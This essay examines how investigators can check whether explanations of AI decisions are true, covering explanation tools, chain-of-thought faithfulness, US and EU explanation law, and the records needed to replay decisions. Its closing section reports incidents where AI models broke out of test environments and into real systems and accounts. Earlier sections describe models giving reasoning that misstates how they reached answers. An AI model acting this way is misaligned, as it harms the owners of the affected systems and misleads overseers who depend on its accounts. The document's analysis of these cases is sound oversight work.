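# Which Explanations of AI Decisions an Investigator Can Verify

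## What verifying an explanation means

Banks, courts, employers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people or to advise the staff who make them. Some AI systems also act on their own by sending messages, changing files and running programs. When someone disputes a decision or action, an employee, a software tool built to explain the system, or the system itself usually gives a reason for it. Verifying the explanation means finding out whether that reason produced the decision or action. This is separate from judging whether the decision was good or whether the reason would have been a good one.

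Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants out of 100, and the bank refuses anyone below 60. A typical applicant scores 75. One applicant loses 12 points for her debts and 8 for her postcode, which leaves her at 55, so the bank refuses her. Either deduction alone would have left her above 60. The bank could send her one of three letters. The first attributes the refusal to both her debts and her postcode, which is the true basis. The second mentions only her debts, which is true but incomplete. The third says she has spent too little time in her current job. She did just change jobs, and a cautious lender might well care about that, but the model never used the information, which somebody found in her file after the decision.

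The bank in this story is the provider, the organisation that runs the AI system and supplies the explanation. Each letter contains a stated reason, which is any account of why a decision was made, regardless of who or what wrote it. The investigator is a third party, such as a regulator, court expert, auditor or incident reviewer, who has to judge whether the stated reason is true without relying on the word of whoever gave it. The letter about her job is a post-hoc rationalization, a justification fitted to a decision that was based on something else.

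All three letters could convince her. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. A faithful explanation names the factors that caused the decision and how they did so. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because legal consequences depend on it.

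Jacovi and Goldberg also want to keep human judgment out of the test for faithfulness. Someone who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that an explanation is useful doesn't establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would learn when to trust the model, even though none of the highlights would reflect how it reached its decisions.

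So the investigator has to test the explanation indirectly. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models. A proxy is useful only if it could have counted against the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this of any check, and recalls explanation methods whose output stayed the same after researchers had scrambled the model, which showed that the methods explained nothing about it.

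Refuting an explanation method is also easier than confirming it. One counterexample can show that a method is unfaithful, while proving it faithful might require checking every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unattainable because every explanation simplifies. They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a certain type of case, or even for a single decision. That standard suits an investigator, who rarely needs to vouch for a method in general and usually has to explain one refusal.

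### The kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input factor a score meant to show how much it contributed to one decision. In the loan case, debts would score minus 12 and postcode minus 8. A local explanation is a simple rule offered as a good approximation of a complex model near one case. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the facts would have changed the decision. For example, it is true that the applicant would have got the loan with smaller debts, but this explanation omits the postcode.

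The remaining kinds of explanation require some background on language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large arrangement of simple calculations. It takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves chance, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what it computes. Programmers didn't write the resulting rules, so they can't look them up when someone asks about a decision. When a language model works as an agent, other software carries out the commands in the text it produces.

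Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. The network computes the answer from a text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but nothing guarantees that it does. Someone can also ask the model afterwards why it did what it did, and the network answers by continuing the text once more. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that this amounts to introspection, because the same process that made the prediction also generates the explanation, without access to information about how the prediction came about. Researchers can also get evidence from a model's internals by recording or altering the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, to see which of them bear on the output.

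### Four requirements for a faithful explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four requirements that an explanation must meet. They were written for chain of thought but apply just as well to a bank's letter.

The first requirement is causal relevance, which means that each step in the explanation must affect the outcome. Suppose a model works out the square root of 144 and its reasoning includes the line "144 = 12 × 12". If the model still answers 12 when that line is deleted, the line did not affect the answer.

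Causal dependence requires that the conclusion come from the reasons given. For example, a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm has a third side of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. If a question asking for the perimeter includes the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", a model may work through the geometry correctly, copy 32 at the last step and never mention that line. Its answer would then come from the false line, not from the geometry it gave as its reasons.

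A complete explanation includes every critical cause, though Barez and colleagues do not require it to include every internal calculation. Researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, with components that respond to sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

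Finally, soundness means that the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, whether logical or legal. A model's reasoning is unsound if, for example, it miscalculates the long side of the same triangle as 16, then adds 13 instead a few lines later without comment. It reaches the correct total of 30, but the written steps would have given 33.

Barez and colleagues first describe soundness as "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason badly, but then contradict this by calling all four requirements jointly necessary. An investigator can't require soundness, because a faithful account of a bad decision will report bad reasoning. If the bank's model marked the applicant down for her postcode because of an absurd pattern in old data, the investigator needs to know about that pattern. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise note that a model can give a wrong answer together with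 an explanation that faithfully reflects how it got there.

Conversely, reasoning text can present a valid path to a solution without reflecting the process that generated the answer (*State over Tokens*, 2025). Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it from textbook medicine. A doctor could check every line of that justification and find no fault, but learn nothing about how the model will diagnose the next patient.

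The tests of whether a reason is true are therefore relevance, dependence and completeness. The bank's letter about debts passes the first two but fails on completeness. The letter about her job fails on relevance, because the model would have refused her however long she had been in it.

### When the account was written, and what it rests on

"Post hoc" means "after the event", and computer scientists use it for any tool that explains a model's output once the output exists. But in "post-hoc rationalization", the complaint is that the explanation is untrue. An explanation can be true or false whether it comes before or after the decision. A driver who explains, after the engine has died, that she forgot to press the clutch may be right. A loan officer who has already made up his mind can write a careful memo before he signs the refusal, giving reasons that played no part in his decision.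 A language model can do the same. In a case that Barez and colleagues describe, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation before its answer, but its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, a well-known attack on explanation tools, Babic and Cohen (2023) call the leading post-hoc tools "insincere-by-design". They are criticizing how the tools work, and they add in a footnote that they do not mean software has intentions. Their main example is LIME, a tool by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues that produces local explanations. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, obtains the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. If f is the model and g the simple rule, LIME fits g so that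 the total of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² over all the altered copies z is small. The factor π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original case, and a complexity penalty limits the number of terms in g. SHAP, the other leading tool, uses a formula from game theory to estimate each factor's average contribution.

The rule g cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, the bank could replace the model with g. It is only an approximation, and the next applicant may get a different one. Babic and Cohen illustrate this with a hypothetical law school that admits students on test scores and college grades. Near the average applicant, the approximation and the model agree. For someone with a very high test score of 175, the approximation implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, but the model requires 3.4. An applicant with that score who relied on the explanation and raised her average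 only to 3.0 would be rejected again.

Babic and Cohen compare an explanation algorithm to a court clerk. A prisoner asks why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's files, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he was denied because he lacked one. But the successful prisoners might also all have worn blue T-shirts. In their view, an explanation algorithm has no means of distinguishing the reason for a decision from a feature that happened to coincide with it.

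The usual reply is that simplifying an explanation does not make it false. *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (Cardiff University, 2024) gives the example of a driver explaining a stalled engine, who leaves out nearly all the physics and still gives the real explanation. Similarly, the ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules but explains the behaviour of gases well, except where that attraction matters. On this view, an omission misleads only if it gives the reader the wrong idea of which intervention would have altered the outcome.

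Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts the principle but is more critical of the tools. She compares the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, let deposits from roads spread only 5 km but those from farms much further. Both simplify, but the 5 km limit shifted blame from motorways to farms. In her analysis, the leading methods of feature attribution and counterfactual explanation often fail in the same way as the Dutch model. She cites a comparison in which the best feature-attribution method only approached 85% agreement with the model it was explaining.

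The comparison with the clerk seems slightly unfair. He only reads files that the judge has already decided, whereas LIME runs altered inputs through the model and records the outputs. A clerk who could resubmit the prisoner's file with a diploma added, and then with a different shirt, would soon learn which change affected the decision. But the rest of the criticism holds. LIME's stand-in for the model may be wrong for this particular applicant, and she cannot tell from the explanation whether it is, so someone has to check it against the model itself.

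Babic and Cohen discuss an objection from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that a bank owes a refused applicant a legitimate justification consistent with the facts, which need not be the actual cause of the refusal. They respond with the example of a man whose date rejects him for being under six feet tall and soon starts seeing someone who is 5′8″. Hearing that height is one of many permissible reasons would not console him, because he wanted to know her actual reason. Laws differ on which kind of reason a lender must give. Anyone with the applicant's file can check a justification in Hadfield's sense without examining the model. The letter about the new job would pass that check, but the check would not reveal the role of the postcode.

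People also misreport their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The rightmost pair beat the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general theories about causes, and so are right when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. They concede that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual interpretation of the study, arguing that introspection is about the process of deciding, not what triggered it. An investigator needs to find the cause either way, and the experimenters found it by comparing choices across positions. But the comparison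 shows only that position influenced the group, not which people it influenced. None of them could repeat the choice as if they had never made it, whereas an investigator can sometimes run software again on the same case.

### Four levels of access

Whether an investigator can do that depends on what the provider hands over. In the loan case the possibilities are roughly these:

1. Decisions and explanations only. The investigator can compare letters across applicants and look for contradictions, such as someone equally new to a job who got the loan. This can cast doubt on a stated reason. It cannot establish one.
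2. Free queries. The investigator can submit applications of her own design, changing the debts in one and the postcode in another, and see which changes alter the result. She still has to trust that the system answering her is the one that refused the loan.
3. Full records and replay. The investigator has everything that went into the original decision and can run the system again from that recorded situation, unchanged or with one thing altered. With a language model she needs many runs, because the output varies by chance.
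4. The model's internals. The investigator can examine weights and activations, and so look for causes that leave no trace in the text, like the lookup table behind 36 + 59.

Auditors call queries alone "black-box" access, access to a system's internals "white-box" access, and access to documents, source code and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query the system freely. An investigator who has only decisions and explanations falls below that minimum. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) concludes that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, because internals allow stronger tests and documents help auditors decide what to test for.

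The levels of access are not strictly cumulative. A team could have a model's weights but no record of the disputed decision, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats outside-the-box access as separate from the rest. It reports that third parties can often only query the most advanced systems, at the developer's discretion.

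## What the law requires a stated reason to show

Most decisions need no official explanation. Jurors, for example, don't have to say why they acquitted someone. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, found that the law tends to demand an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about a mistake would help, and there is some reason to suspect one. In their view, a useful explanation identifies the main factors, shows whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, or explains why two similar cases were treated differently. They argued that AI systems should, for now, meet the standard the law already applies to people.

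Some laws require only that a stated reason be specific, while others require it to be the actual reason for the decision. Few give the person who receives the reason any way to check whether it is the actual one.

### Reasons given by government agencies

The Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943) stops a US government agency from defending a decision in court with reasons its lawyers thought of later, even if they are better than the ones its officials gave. In that case, the managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC let other holders convert such shares into stock in the new company, but made the managers surrender theirs at cost plus 4% interest. It found no fraud, but relied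 on older court rulings that it interpreted as forbidding people in a position of trust from trading in this way.

The justices found that those rulings did not forbid this. The SEC's lawyers argued that the agency's long experience with reorganisations supported the order anyway. That might have been a good reason, but the SEC hadn't acted on it, so the Supreme Court sent the case back. Judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

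The rule is stricter than the ones courts apply to lower courts and to Congress. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, points out that an appeal court may uphold a lower court's decision even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons, and that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated. In *Chenery*, the justices treated the SEC differently because Congress had left this policy choice to the agency, and a judge who supplied the missing reason would be making the choice in the agency's place.

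*Chenery* settles which reason a court must judge, but not whether that reason is true. Justice Black, dissenting, complained that the SEC would only have to reword its opinion, and he was more or less right. When the case returned in 1947, Justice Murphy wrote that the SEC had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the Court upheld the order. The rule still helps an investigator because the agency can't keep replacing its stated reason. If an agency relied on an AI system's score and ran an explanation tool only after someone sued, the tool's output would look much like the lawyers' argument in *Chenery*, a reason that nobody had given when the agency made its decision.

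The question of whether a stated reason must be true came up in 2019. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, he told Congress under oath that he did so "solely" because the Justice Department had asked for the data in December 2017 to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in elections.

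In the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), one majority found that Ross had weighed the evidence and that his decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained". A different majority found that his stated reason "seems to have been contrived". Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the opinion, found the reason plausible but not faithful. He was the only justice in both majorities, according to the list of votes in Willamette Law Online's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

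Courts normally read only the file that the agency submits, and don't ask what officials were really thinking without a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". In this case, Ross himself filed a further memo soon after the lawsuits began, disclosing that he had been considering adding the question for some time and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers then asked for the rest of the file. The government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material, and the trial judge ordered further evidence from outside the file. The Supreme Court thought that the judge had ordered this evidence too soon, but that the 12,000 pages later largely justified the order.

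With all this material, the justices could compare Ross's account with what his department had done:

1. Ross began working to add the question about a week after taking office. Nothing in the file from that stage connected the project with the Voting Rights Act. A reason that officials came up with later could hardly have prompted the project.
2. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his own task to "find the best rationale". He first approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, so a need for voting-rights data can't have been what he was trying to meet.
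3. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General himself. Its letter drew heavily on contributions from Ross's own staff and advisers, and it asked specifically for a census question, where an agency short of data would normally just ask for data.
4. The Census Bureau then offered to discuss other ways of providing the data, and the Justice Department declined. A department that needed the data would presumably have wanted to talk.

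Roberts wrote that no single step was improper. Officials often arrive with a policy in mind and look for allies, and a court can't reject a stated reason just because there were also unstated ones. But Ross had given only one reason, and the file showed that it had played an insignificant role. The Supreme Court never established his real reason, which the trial judge had called unknown but unrelated to the Voting Rights Act. So an investigator can reject a stated reason without finding the true one, which is usually much harder.

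The Court sent the decision back for a better explanation, leaving open the possibility of a citizenship question. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. Roberts conceded that courts rarely review a record this extensive and said that such review should be rare.

Most of the evidence against Ross was what officials had written and said to one another. A scoring model produces no such record, so examining a bank's internal communications would show why the bank chose the model but not why the model gave one applicant a lower score.

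### Scores that teachers could not check

Houston's school district bought a system called EVAAS, which used students' test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to their progress. The district used the scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS, the company behind the system, treated its equations and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which did not check the scores itself.

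The US Constitution's guarantee of due process protects many public employees from losing their jobs without a fair procedure. They must receive enough detail about the case against them to show any error in it. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that Houston teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. Someone could lose a job because of a typing mistake in the data or a fault in the code, without anybody noticing the error. Even a mistake that was found was hard to correct, because recalculating one teacher's score meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

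The judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial. He reasoned that if a public body bases such serious decisions on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to end the policy rather than make SAS publish its secrets. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

This is one trial court's ruling, made before any trial, and the constitutional guarantee binds public bodies, not private banks. But the ruling comes closer than *Chenery* to what an investigator needs. The teachers knew the stated reason, a low score, but the judge objected that they had no way to test it.

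### Reasons for refusing credit

Private lenders in the United States must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending and entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it can either include the reasons or tell her that she has a right to ask for them.

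The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the notice rule, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored. It must name every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how the factor relates to repaying a loan, as with the age of her car. If a model screens applicants first and an employee then reviews those who pass, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed.

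Of the three letters the bank might have sent, the one about the applicant's new job breaks these rules, because the model never scored that factor. The letter that mentions only her debts probably breaks them too, since it omits her postcode, which was just as decisive. The letter that names both complies. It doesn't have to say how either factor counted against her, because the CFPB accepts "length of residence" as a reason even when the lender means that the applicant hasn't lived there long enough. Regulation B therefore requires only part of a faithful explanation, since the lender must name the causes of its decision but need not explain how they worked.

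It also leaves the lender some choice about which causes to call principal. One accepted method compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants. If the typical applicant's scores are those averages, she is 12 points short on debts and 8 on postcode, so her debts come first. Another accepted method compares her with people who only just passed. Suppose those people had lost an average of 14 points for debts and 1 for postcode, which would put them at exactly 60. Compared with them, she does slightly better on debts, and only the postcode counts against her. Two honest lenders with the same model could therefore give her different main reasons. Both methods measure her distance from an average, and neither tests what would have changed the decision.

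The applicant herself can check very little of this. The Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to see any credit score the lender used and the key factors that lowered it. But those factors explain the credit score, and the lender may have refused her for another reason, so the CFPB doesn't accept them as a substitute for the lender's own reasons.

Complex models made the duty harder to meet, but the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) made no exception for lenders who could no longer tell why their own systems had refused someone. A lender may not use an algorithm if doing so means it can't give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods is no defence. In a note, the CFPB added that after-the-fact explanation tools only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some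 models. Lenders therefore needed evidence for the reasons they gave, though they had to satisfy only themselves.

Many lenders use the sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which list common reasons for refusal. In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders against relying on that list when the true reason wasn't on it.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The notice of withdrawal, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but says the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

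The National Consumer Law Center, which advises consumers' lawyers, points out that the withdrawal left the statute, Regulation B and the official interpretations unchanged, and that the CFPB criticised none of the guidance on its merits (NCLC 2025). The circulars had mostly spelled out existing rules. The ban on ticking the nearest available reason, for instance, comes from the official comments on the sample forms. A court can still reach the conclusions of the 2022 circular by reading the regulation. But the CFPB is no longer committed to reading it that way, and its explicit warning about explanation tools is gone.

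The CFPB has since changed Regulation B. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. None of them concerns the notice of reasons, but one still matters to an investigator because it removed liability for "disparate impact", under which a lender could be at fault for a practice that disadvantaged one group, even if it did not intend to. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its own enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

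Suppose the bank's postcode deduction falls mainly on Black applicants. An investigator using disparate impact could begin with the pattern of refusals and ask the bank to defend it. Under the new rule, she has to show that the bank meant to discriminate, so the case centres on the real reason for its decisions. A bank that wants to hide that reason also has more to gain from a convincing false one.

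### Explanation rights in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal information. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, with legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where it permits such decisions, the person can usually demand that a human step in and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

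The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must show in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. An Austrian court had already held that the agency told her too little about the assessment, and she was trying to enforce that ruling.

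The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. Neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough, because she couldn't have understood either. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough, which is a counterfactual explanation.

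Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal them, and the Court held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. In Houston, the trade secret remained protected, but the scores could no longer be used. Under the EU procedure, the company can keep using its system, but the authority or court sees the withheld information.

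That makes the official a possible investigator, although under the ruling she receives the material to decide what to disclose, not to test the explanation. The Austrian court that referred the case had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if it lets the person establish that the decision really rested on what the company told her. The Court of Justice did not make that a condition. "Actually applied" requires the explanation to be true, but the applicant may still be unable to verify it.

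Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) quotes the article in full. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. A person has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's restriction on decisions that a machine makes alone, the right applies even when an employee made the final choice. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, though it may know little about how its supplier built the system.

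Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Those requirements are in Chapter III of the Act and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the proposal did not change the date for Article 86. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so a company might argue that Article 86 covers no systems until those rules take effect.

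A refused borrower may have a right to an explanation without Article 86, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that other EU law does provide it for credit scoring. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, entitles a consumer to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other economic circumstances.

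### Explanation or justification

All these laws require, in some form, an explanation of why the decision came out as it did. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that the law would do better to openly require a justification, showing that the decision was a good one. The paper borrows a distinction from philosophy between a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, and a normative reason, which makes the action right whether or not anyone had it in mind. It argues that tools such as LIME and SHAP promise motivating reasons but can provide at most normative ones.

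Much of their case concerns trust. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because trials and regulators had given them good grounds to rely on it. Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee trust. They imagine a simple, open algorithm that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Nobody should trust this algorithm, even though everyone can see how it works. In their view, a system deserves trust if it is reliable and distributes its benefits and harms in an ethically acceptable way, even if nobody can explain its individual decisions.

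Górski reaches a similar position from credit law. He thinks applicants get either too little information, such as a notice that an AI system was involved, or too much, such as weights and formulas that they can't connect with their own lives. Either way, the lender formally complies with the law but the applicant learns nothing useful. He compares the problem to a distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at an idea and how they defend it, and says lenders should have to defend their decisions by legal and social standards. He proposes reading the right to explanation broadly, so that it includes a legal justification as well as a technical account.

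This seems right for some questions. A hospital deciding whether to use an organ-allocation system at all needs to know who would get the organs and whether that is fair, and it couldn't learn either from an account of the system's calculations.

But a justification cannot reveal a hidden ground, such as the bank's use of the postcode. If the algorithm in the red sports car example were opaque, the hospital could justify turning a patient down by pointing to her age, her test results and the shortage of organs. Those reasons could all be true and relevant, and she would never find out about the rule on cars. Babic and colleagues can object to that rule only because everyone in their example knows it exists. They might reply that an audit of the whole system could expose it, which is true if the auditors thought to compare patients by the cars they drove. But the audit still wouldn't tell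 this patient whether she would have received an organ without the rule.

Credit law has the same difficulty. To show that it considered only relevant economic circumstances, as the Consumer Credit Directive requires, a lender has to show what its decision was actually based on. Górski's broad reading can accommodate this because it keeps the technical explanation, but a law that required only a justification could not.

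Babic and colleagues also argue from the practice of appeal judges, who look for errors and ask whether the reasons in a judgment are sound, without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives. This is a fair description of appeals, but *Chenery* shows why it doesn't apply to every decision-maker. An appeal court can supply a better legal reason for a trial judge's decision because finding the law is the appeal court's own job, but it can't supply a reason for an agency exercising discretion that Congress gave to the agency alone. A bank choosing its borrowers is more like the agency. It could reasonably have lent to the applicant or refused her, so showing that there was a good reason to refuse doesn't show that the bank refused for that reason. In the census case, the stated reason would have been adequate if true, but the Supreme Court still examined whether it was the real one,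 because accepting contrived reasons, Roberts wrote, "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise".

### Stating a reason and supplying evidence for it

A law that requires the true reason may still do little to help anyone verify it. Regulation B is the clearest case. It explicitly forbids the letter about the new job, but the applicant who receives that letter can't distinguish it from one sent by a lender whose decision did depend on her job. She has only the letter, which is the lowest level of access. To get more, she has to interest a regulator or sue, and she has no particular reason to do either because nothing in the letter suggests a problem.

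A duty to keep records helps only if someone can later read them. Requiring an explanation from a tool also helps little if the provider can choose the tool, since different tools can produce different reasons for the same decision, as Bordt and colleagues have stressed.

The burden usually falls on the person who doubts the reason. In the census case, the challengers were state governments and organisations with experienced lawyers, and they obtained the 12,000 pages only after Ross's own memo had undermined his account. The Houston teachers, however, didn't have to prove that any score was wrong, because the judge treated the lack of any way to check the scores as a defect in itself. No comparable rule protects someone refused by a private US lender. The EU's procedure for trade secrets at least gives the disputed material to an authority or a court, but only if somebody asks for it, and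 the official who receives it has to be able to tell whether it matches the system that made the decision.

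## Records and access an investigator needs

An authority can test an explanation only if the files it obtains from the provider contain enough to run the decision again. For a simple scoring model, the files need to include the applicant's data as the model received it and the version of the model in use when the decision was made. Running that version on that data will produce the same score. A language model requires much more, because everything in the text it processes can influence its output, and an agent keeps adding to that text as it opens web pages and runs commands.

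### What to keep

Suppose the bank switches to a language model that reads each application, looks up the bank's lending policy, requests a credit report and then recommends a decision. It recommends refusing the applicant. To find out why, an investigator needs the following:

1. The exact input, meaning the application as the model received it, typing errors included. She tests a stated reason by changing one fact and leaving the rest alone. If she works from a tidied copy, she has changed other things too and can't tell which change made the difference.
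2. The bank's instructions to the model, which applicants never see. A line about risky postcodes could be the real cause of the refusal, and a replay without that line would wrongly clear the postcode.
3. The documents the model retrieved, as they stood that day. If the bank has since rewritten its lending policy, a replay that looks the policy up again will test the new one. She then can't check a refusal letter that cites the old one.
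4. The results from tools, such as the credit report. A fresh request would return the applicant's current record, so the replay would test a different case.
5. The model version. Companies update and retire models, sometimes without changing the product's name. With only the current version, she can't tell whether a different result casts doubt on the stated reason or just reflects an update.
6. The sampling settings, which govern how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. One of them, temperature, controls how often it picks unlikely words. At a lower temperature than the bank used, a refusal that came up once in 20 runs might never appear, so any rates she measured would be wrong.
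7. The full reasoning text. The model's answer came from a text that included those exact words, so she needs them to restart a run halfway through. She also needs them to check whether the model mentioned a factor that influenced it. A summary may leave out the one sentence that did.

Many companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, but outsiders can sometimes get the full text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

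An investigator with the tool results and access to the same model can also test whether the model interpreted evidence selectively. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had got into real computer systems during security exercises. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed each tool result from that incident, without the surrounding text, to fresh copies of the model. The copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system, which suggests that the model had interpreted the evidence selectively during the incident.

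An investigator may need to test a version of the model that the company never released. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tests of the finished model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A company therefore has to keep its intermediate versions too, or the investigator will test the wrong model. She also needs some assurance that she has received the right version. A commitment, a cryptographic seal that fixes which model the provider used, is meant to provide that assurance.

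When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a gap in the records at any point can prevent an investigator from tracing an action back to its source data. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a "decision–action lineage", a record that runs from the source data to the action and its effects, with a minimum set of fields for each stage and an entry for every handoff between agents.

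### How many replays are enough

A language model may give a different answer when an investigator reruns it, even if the record of the original run is perfect. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but often doesn't remove it, because rounding can vary with what else the hardware is processing.

One of the models in Anthropic's assessment, an internal research model, broke into other people's accounts and then stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it carried on attacking in most of the runs, so Anthropic concluded that the original decision to stop may have been luck. Someone who had only the transcript would have overestimated the model's judgment.

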